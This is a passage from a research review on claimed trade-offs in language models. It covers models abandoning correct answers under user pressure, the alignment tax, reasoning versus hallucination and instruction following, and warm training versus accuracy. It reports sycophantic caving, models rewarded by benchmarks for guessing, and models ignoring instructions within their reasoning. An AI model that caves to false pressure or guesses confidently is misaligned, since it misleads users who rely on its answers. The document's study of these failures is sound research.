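| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

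In two of these three pairs, the longer reply roughly doubled the correction rate without reducing resistance. In the third, Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the model gave up about 5 points more of its correct answers but fixed 31 points more of its wrong ones, a far better trade-off than any of the quick methods achieved.

### The break-even rule

Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be its accuracy before the challenge, k its cave rate and c its correction rate. The challenge repairs a fraction c of the wrong answers, which are a share 1 − a of the total, and spoils a fraction k of the right ones:

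change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, a = 0.66, c = 0.432 and k = 0.136, so

0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = +0.057

or 5.7 points. Setting the change to zero gives the accuracy at which gains and losses cancel:

a* = c / (c + k)

A challenge raises a model's accuracy if its first-round accuracy is below a* and lowers it if above. With long replies, this model's a* is 76%, well above its accuracy of 66%, so a challenge raises its accuracy. With short replies, a* is only 59%, so the same challenge lowers it. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-2 7B had an a* of 74.2% and a first-round accuracy of 76.6%. It lost 1.2 points even with long replies, but the loss was within the margin of error.

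The rule is arithmetic, so it always holds, but its result depends on who challenges the model. Lee's user challenged every answer. Real users who know something about a subject will challenge wrong answers more often than right ones. For them, *a* should be the model's accuracy on the answers they challenge, which strengthens the case for openness.

The same reasoning applies to Hussain and Nielbo's methods. On MMLU, Reflection raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. It therefore helps overall only if the model is right in more than 15.3 / (15.3 + 7.9), or about 66%, of its disagreements with a unanimous group. This makes Reflection a poor choice for a developer who expects good advice from other models.

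### What the model lacks when it can't check

Lee also looked for the trade-off inside the models by training a simple classifier on their internal activity. The classifier learned to predict whether a model would change its answer, using only questions that the model had first got wrong. With short replies, it also helped to predict which correct answers the model would give up, so the same general readiness to change might lie behind both. With 1,024-token replies, adding the classifier did not improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence.

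Steering gave similar results. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced caving from 6.1% to 0.0% but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model answered without reasoning in this experiment, so it too had no chance to check.

Lee then switched the steering on only when another classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the true answers to decide when to steer. Steering could easily stop the model from changing its mind, but the classifier couldn't identify well enough when it should.

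Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Lee ran them in compressed form with their built-in reasoning mode switched off. All the questions were multiple choice, and the only kind of challenge Lee used contained no argument. Larger models facing a detailed but mistaken objection may behave differently. Like Hussain and Nielbo's study, Lee's gave no model extra room to think without a challenge, so some of the improvement may come from the thinking alone.

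### Training for both

Training can change a model's knowledge as well as how readily it changes its answers. Besides the resistance-only training that made Llama-3.1-8B so stubborn, Tan and colleagues tried a second kind, Holistic DPO, in which the preferred replies refute misleading arguments and accept valid ones.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Academic: resistance | Academic: receptivity | Safety: resistance | Safety: receptivity |
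|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 99% | 6% | 72% |
| Resistance only | 93% | 14% | 99% | 1% |
| Balanced | 26% | 89% | 86% | 70% |

On safety questions, balanced training raised resistance by 80 points with almost no loss of receptivity. On academic questions, it raised resistance by 23 points and lowered receptivity by 9. The results probably differ because the training also taught the model to recognise safe answers. Before any persuasion, its accuracy rose from 72% to 89% on safety questions but stayed at about 37% on academic ones. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two subject areas. The higher accuracy also left only about 50 wrong safety answers on which to measure receptivity, down from about 130.

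*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared three training methods in medicine. In its test, a user presses a model over three turns to abandon a correct diagnosis, for instance by posing as a senior doctor or offering a plausible but false physiological argument. GPT-4o gave up 96% of its correct diagnoses when a supposed chief of medicine disagreed, but only 16% when the user just kept asking it to check.

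Their method, R-FT, trains a model on dialogues in which a stronger model keeps a correct diagnosis under pressure. They compared it with Tan and colleagues' method and with persuasion-balanced training (PBT), an earlier attempt to teach models both to resist bad pressure and to accept good corrections. The first column gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The second gives results from a separate test in which the user supplied valid clinical evidence against a wrong diagnosis.

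| Method | Kept correct diagnosis under pressure | Accepted valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 11% | 98% |
| PBT | 61% | 78% |
| R-FT | 99.8% | 60% |

Among the three methods, those that made the model better at resisting bad pressure also made it less willing to accept good corrections. Xiao and colleagues also combined the two tests into an overall score, on which R-FT got 90%, PBT 68% and DuET-PD 36%. That score gives more weight to resistance because the model's first diagnosis was right about three-quarters of the time. Based on the figures in the table, DuET-PD would score higher than R-FT only if the model were wrong in more than about 70% of its disagreements.

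Three methods with different training data can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, and there is reason to doubt that it is. The valid corrections came with clinical evidence and the pressure did not, so a model could in principle tell them apart by content, although the false physiological arguments would make this harder. R-FT rewarded a model for keeping a correct diagnosis, so we would expect some loss of receptivity to corrections. Adding dialogues to the training data in which the model rightly changes its diagnosis would test whether that loss is necessary.

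Being able to reason about a case wasn't enough to resist pressure. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on correct reasoning, in dialogues without pressure, it kept 6% of its correct diagnoses, up from under 2%. A model also has to learn to rely on its own check when someone contradicts it.

The trade-off is therefore fundamental where the model has no independent way to check the answer, which includes much factual recall. If it has only a vague confidence in its first answer and someone else's word, no instruction or training can make it keep the right answers and give up only the wrong ones. Where a model can derive the answer, or has learned enough to recognise it, the trade-off is recipe-bound, and the rates of resisting bad pressure and accepting good corrections can both rise. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking an answer up or running a calculation would raise both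 rates even on questions where reasoning fails, but they haven't tested this.

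## How have other claimed trade-offs fared as new models appeared?

Researchers have claimed many other trade-offs in language models, and some of these claims are old enough to check against later evidence. Five of the best known concern size and truthfulness, safety training and general ability, reasoning and made-up facts, reasoning and following instructions, and warmth and accuracy.

### Larger models and common misconceptions

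Larger language models usually do better on tests than smaller ones, but Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found in *TruthfulQA* that the largest models were generally the least truthful. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J and a T5-based model on 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and politics, that some people get wrong because of a false belief. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

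We would expect this if models learn false answers from their training text, because a larger network can imitate that text, including its misconceptions, more closely. Lin and colleagues therefore thought that fine-tuning models for something other than imitating the web was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making them bigger. If they were right, the trade-off depends on how models are trained.

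Later work supports their remedy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which preference training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening preference alignment raised TruthfulQA scores by about 7 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, without changing the size of either model.

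These results don't show whether large models are still less truthful than small ones when both get this kind of training, and the original claim is untested for current models. Testing it would require comparing several sizes of one current model family. Even then, newer models may have learned the answers, because the questions have been public since 2021.

Size does seem to help with a different kind of factual question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test what models know and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. When Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, suggested that the model's large size might be the reason. But a model can know many obscure facts and still repeat a popular myth, so this doesn't settle the claim about misconceptions.

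### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses when developers train it to behave safely. Much of the recent evidence for it concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition for these models. If θ₀ is the model before safety training, θ is the model afterwards, and J is performance on reasoning tasks, the change is

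Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and there is a tax whenever Δ is negative.

Measuring how much capability a model loses to safety training (the "alignment tax") requires testing the same model before and after that training, so comparing released models can't measure it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is both more capable and safer than its predecessor, but Astra might have been even more capable without safety training. Developers rarely publish scores from before safety training, so outsiders can't calculate the tax for frontier models.

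Researchers can measure a trade-off in models they train themselves. *Safety Tax* (2025) fine-tuned open models on safety data after reasoning training had made them less safe. This restored their safety but lowered their reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. Of two safety datasets, DirectRefusal made the models safer than SafeChain did, but it also lowered their accuracy more. The paper's conclusion covers only this order of training, with reasoning first and safety second.

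A year later, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traced much of the loss to the safety data. Other models or human labellers usually write the reasoning in these datasets, so it differs from what the target model would write. The researchers rewrote the data to resemble the model's own output. Average reasoning accuracy was then 30.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the DirectRefusal dataset, and 21.2% higher for another dataset, while safety held up. The further the data were from the model's own output, the more reasoning accuracy the model lost.

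So part of the tax came from training a model on unfamiliar text and had little to do with safety. But the gains are relative to ordinary fine-tuning rather than to the model before safety training, so they don't show that the tax fell to zero. In November 2026, *SAVeR²* still treated the tax as a problem to solve, and used moderately difficult training examples and rewards that a program can verify.

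The size of the tax also depends on the model and the benchmark. These are the scores from *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* with the alignment setting at 0 and at 2:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| CMMLU (academic knowledge, in Chinese) | 47.6 → 48.0 | 81.8 → 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |

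*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* describes the overall loss as slight. That description fits Llama, which gained a little on two of the three tests, but Qwen lost almost 17 points in mathematics. Later evidence has narrowed the claim of an alignment tax to some models and some safety data, and better data reduce the tax.

### Reasoning and made-up facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, which asks for facts about people.

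| Model | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, although it was the better reasoner. This is weak evidence that reasoning training makes models invent facts, because the panel has only three models, all from one developer, and o1 is a reasoning model too. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, gave a higher share of wrong answers than o3 on SimpleQA (52% against 46%) when OpenAI compared them in August 2025.

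OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones. The PersonQA results are consistent with this. If the rates of correct and false answers are both shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. The share answered correctly was 12 percentage points higher for o3 than for o1, and the share answered falsely was 17 points higher. Most of the difference could therefore come from o3 having a lower threshold for answering.

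Kalai and colleagues explain why training might lower this threshold. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer instead costs a point, the average is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and guessing pays only when p is above one half. Developers who train models to do well on the usual benchmarks therefore reward them for guessing.

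OpenAI made reducing hallucinations one of its aims for GPT-5, and the smaller model changed most. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page with the same title as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives these SimpleQA results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If o4-mini had declined as large a share of questions as GPT-5 Thinking mini did, but at random, its share of right answers would have fallen to about 12%. GPT-5 Thinking mini got 22% right, so it mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. It was better than o4-mini at picking out those questions, as well as more likely to decline.

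OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a smaller change on SimpleQA for the full-size model, from 46% wrong for o3 to 40% for GPT-5 Thinking, with accuracy about the same. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing, GPT-5 Thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. On three sets of open-ended factual questions, also with browsing, error rates were 0.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5 Thinking and 4.5% to 5.7% for o3. But the card's section on hallucinations has no results for PersonQA, the test with the widest gap between o1 and o3, so it can't show whether that gap narrowed in their successor.

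For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the test again, using conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made far fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but as with OpenAI's safety tests, choosing cases that earlier models got wrong favours a new model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hallucination rates in the launch announcement also changed within about a day, Astra's from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra had the lower rate each time, but two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

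AA-Omniscience is a check from outside the developers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model gains nothing by guessing at random. In November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. Artificial Analysis later recorded leading scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and then 44 for GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 67, with 79% of the questions right and so about 12% wrong.

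Google's Gemini 4 Argon has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the current version, at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so Argon must get fewer than about 4% of all the questions wrong. By the same definition, Fable 5.2's rate is 12/21, or 57%, even though it has the highest net score. A low rate alone is no great achievement, since a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, reaches 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

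The claim that better reasoning brings more hallucination has therefore not held up. A narrower trade-off remains between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. Argon's net score implies that it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, well below Fable's 79%. Any model that answers more of the questions it is unsure about will give more right answers and more wrong ones.

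Kalai and colleagues also prove a minimum error rate for base models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should state a false birthday at least 20% of the time, because it is fitted to the distribution of that text. The minimum doesn't apply after post-training, when a model can learn to answer "I don't know".

### Reasoning and following instructions

In May 2025, two groups reported that reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 open reasoning models 420 mathematics problems with instructions attached, such as using no commas or answering in Chinese. A program checked whether each answer complied. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on only 50.71% of the problems. Fu and colleagues suggested "an inherent trade-off" between reasoning and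 following instructions.

The comparison across models shows the opposite, as the models that were better at math usually followed instructions better too. In the paper's results, the share of problems on which a model followed every instruction correlates at about +0.77 with its accuracy on the same problems without instructions. The correlation is also positive within each of the three size groups, so size alone doesn't explain it.

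Fu and colleagues based their claim on other evidence. Adding instructions lowered the mathematics scores of 21 of the 23 models, but this may only be because problems are harder to solve without commas or capital letters. Their training results are more relevant. Training models to reason, by imitation or by reinforcement learning, improved their mathematics but often made them worse at following instructions, especially as the reasoning grew longer. Limiting the length of the reasoning made them better at following instructions but worse at mathematics. Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer.

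The other group changed only the prompt. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering IFEval, a test of simple instructions. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2% and DeepSeek-V3 from 85.2% to 84.3%. Models that had reasoned first attended less to the words of the instruction while writing their answers.

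Li and colleagues also compared two models with their reasoning versions and found gaps of 0.1 to 1.9 points. Some of the loss was easy to reverse. When models reviewed their reasoning and draft answer before finishing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1% and DeepSeek-V3 reached 88.3%, both above their scores without reasoning. But the same method usually made results worse on ComplexBench, a test of more complicated instructions.

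A model may also follow instructions in its answer but ignore them in its reasoning. Across six reasoning models, *ReasonIF* (2025) measured 57.3% compliance in the answers and 15.6% in the reasoning. Compliance in the reasoning also fell as problems became harder. Checking only the answers would therefore underestimate how often a model fails to reason in the language or format a developer wants.

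Newer results narrow the claim that stronger reasoning comes with weaker instruction following. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted how often models broke instructions when answering business questions from supplied documents. DeepSeek R1 had 1,061 violations and o4-mini had 812, while GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, had substantially fewer and also gave more accurate answers. GPT-5 differs from o4-mini in too many ways to identify the cause, but the result shows that a strong reasoning model can be better at both following instructions and answering accurately. Earlier, Jin and colleagues had taught four base models to follow instructions with little change in their reasoning scores. The trade-off therefore depends on how a model is trained, since training for mathematics alone can weaken instruction following but developers can train for both skills.

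### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested their claim by experiment from the start. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

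The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, about 5 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

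Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks:

- Scores on academic knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.
- The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- Models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.

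The cold models are the most important check because they received the same kind of training but in a different style. The preprint included two of them. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, added GPT-4o as a third and found the same pattern. Asking a model to be warm through its system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

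The new title replaces the preprint's claim that warm training makes models less reliable with the more cautious claim that it "can reduce accuracy". Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect. They suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models learn from human text to associate warmth with agreement. If so, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might break the association, though they leave open whether it would.

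Their test of sycophancy also used only false beliefs stated by users. A warm model might agree more readily with users who are right too, which would offset some of the harm in ordinary conversation. This can't explain the extra errors on questions where the user stated no belief.

The claim that making a model warmer makes it less accurate still stands for the training method used in the experiment, and GPT-5 doesn't refute it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and its main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). But the test didn't measure warmth, which OpenAI may have reduced too. A refutation would need a model that is as warm as those in the experiment and no less accurate than the model it was trained from.

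### Did experiments hold up better than comparisons?

The three claims supported by training experiments have held up better than the two based only on released models. Safety, reasoning and warmth training can each make a model worse in some other way, at least with the methods researchers tested. GPT-5's results undermined the claim about reasoning and hallucination within four months, and the claim about size and truthfulness has no comparable recent test.

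Experimental claims are harder to refute because they are narrower, so success with a different method doesn't contradict them. By contrast, one new model could easily refute the idea that better reasoning always brings more hallucination. The warmth claim is also recent, so researchers have had little time to look for a training method that avoids the loss.

The experiments were also more useful than the o3 figures to people who wanted to remove the trade-off. Researchers could produce the alignment tax in their own models, so they could vary the safety data and find one of its causes. Outsiders couldn't do the same with o3 because only OpenAI could retrain it.

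These five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are famous cases, not a random sample. A claim can become famous because it is surprising, because the evidence is unusually good, or because a later model overturned it. We therefore can't use the share that survived to estimate how often trade-off claims survive in general.
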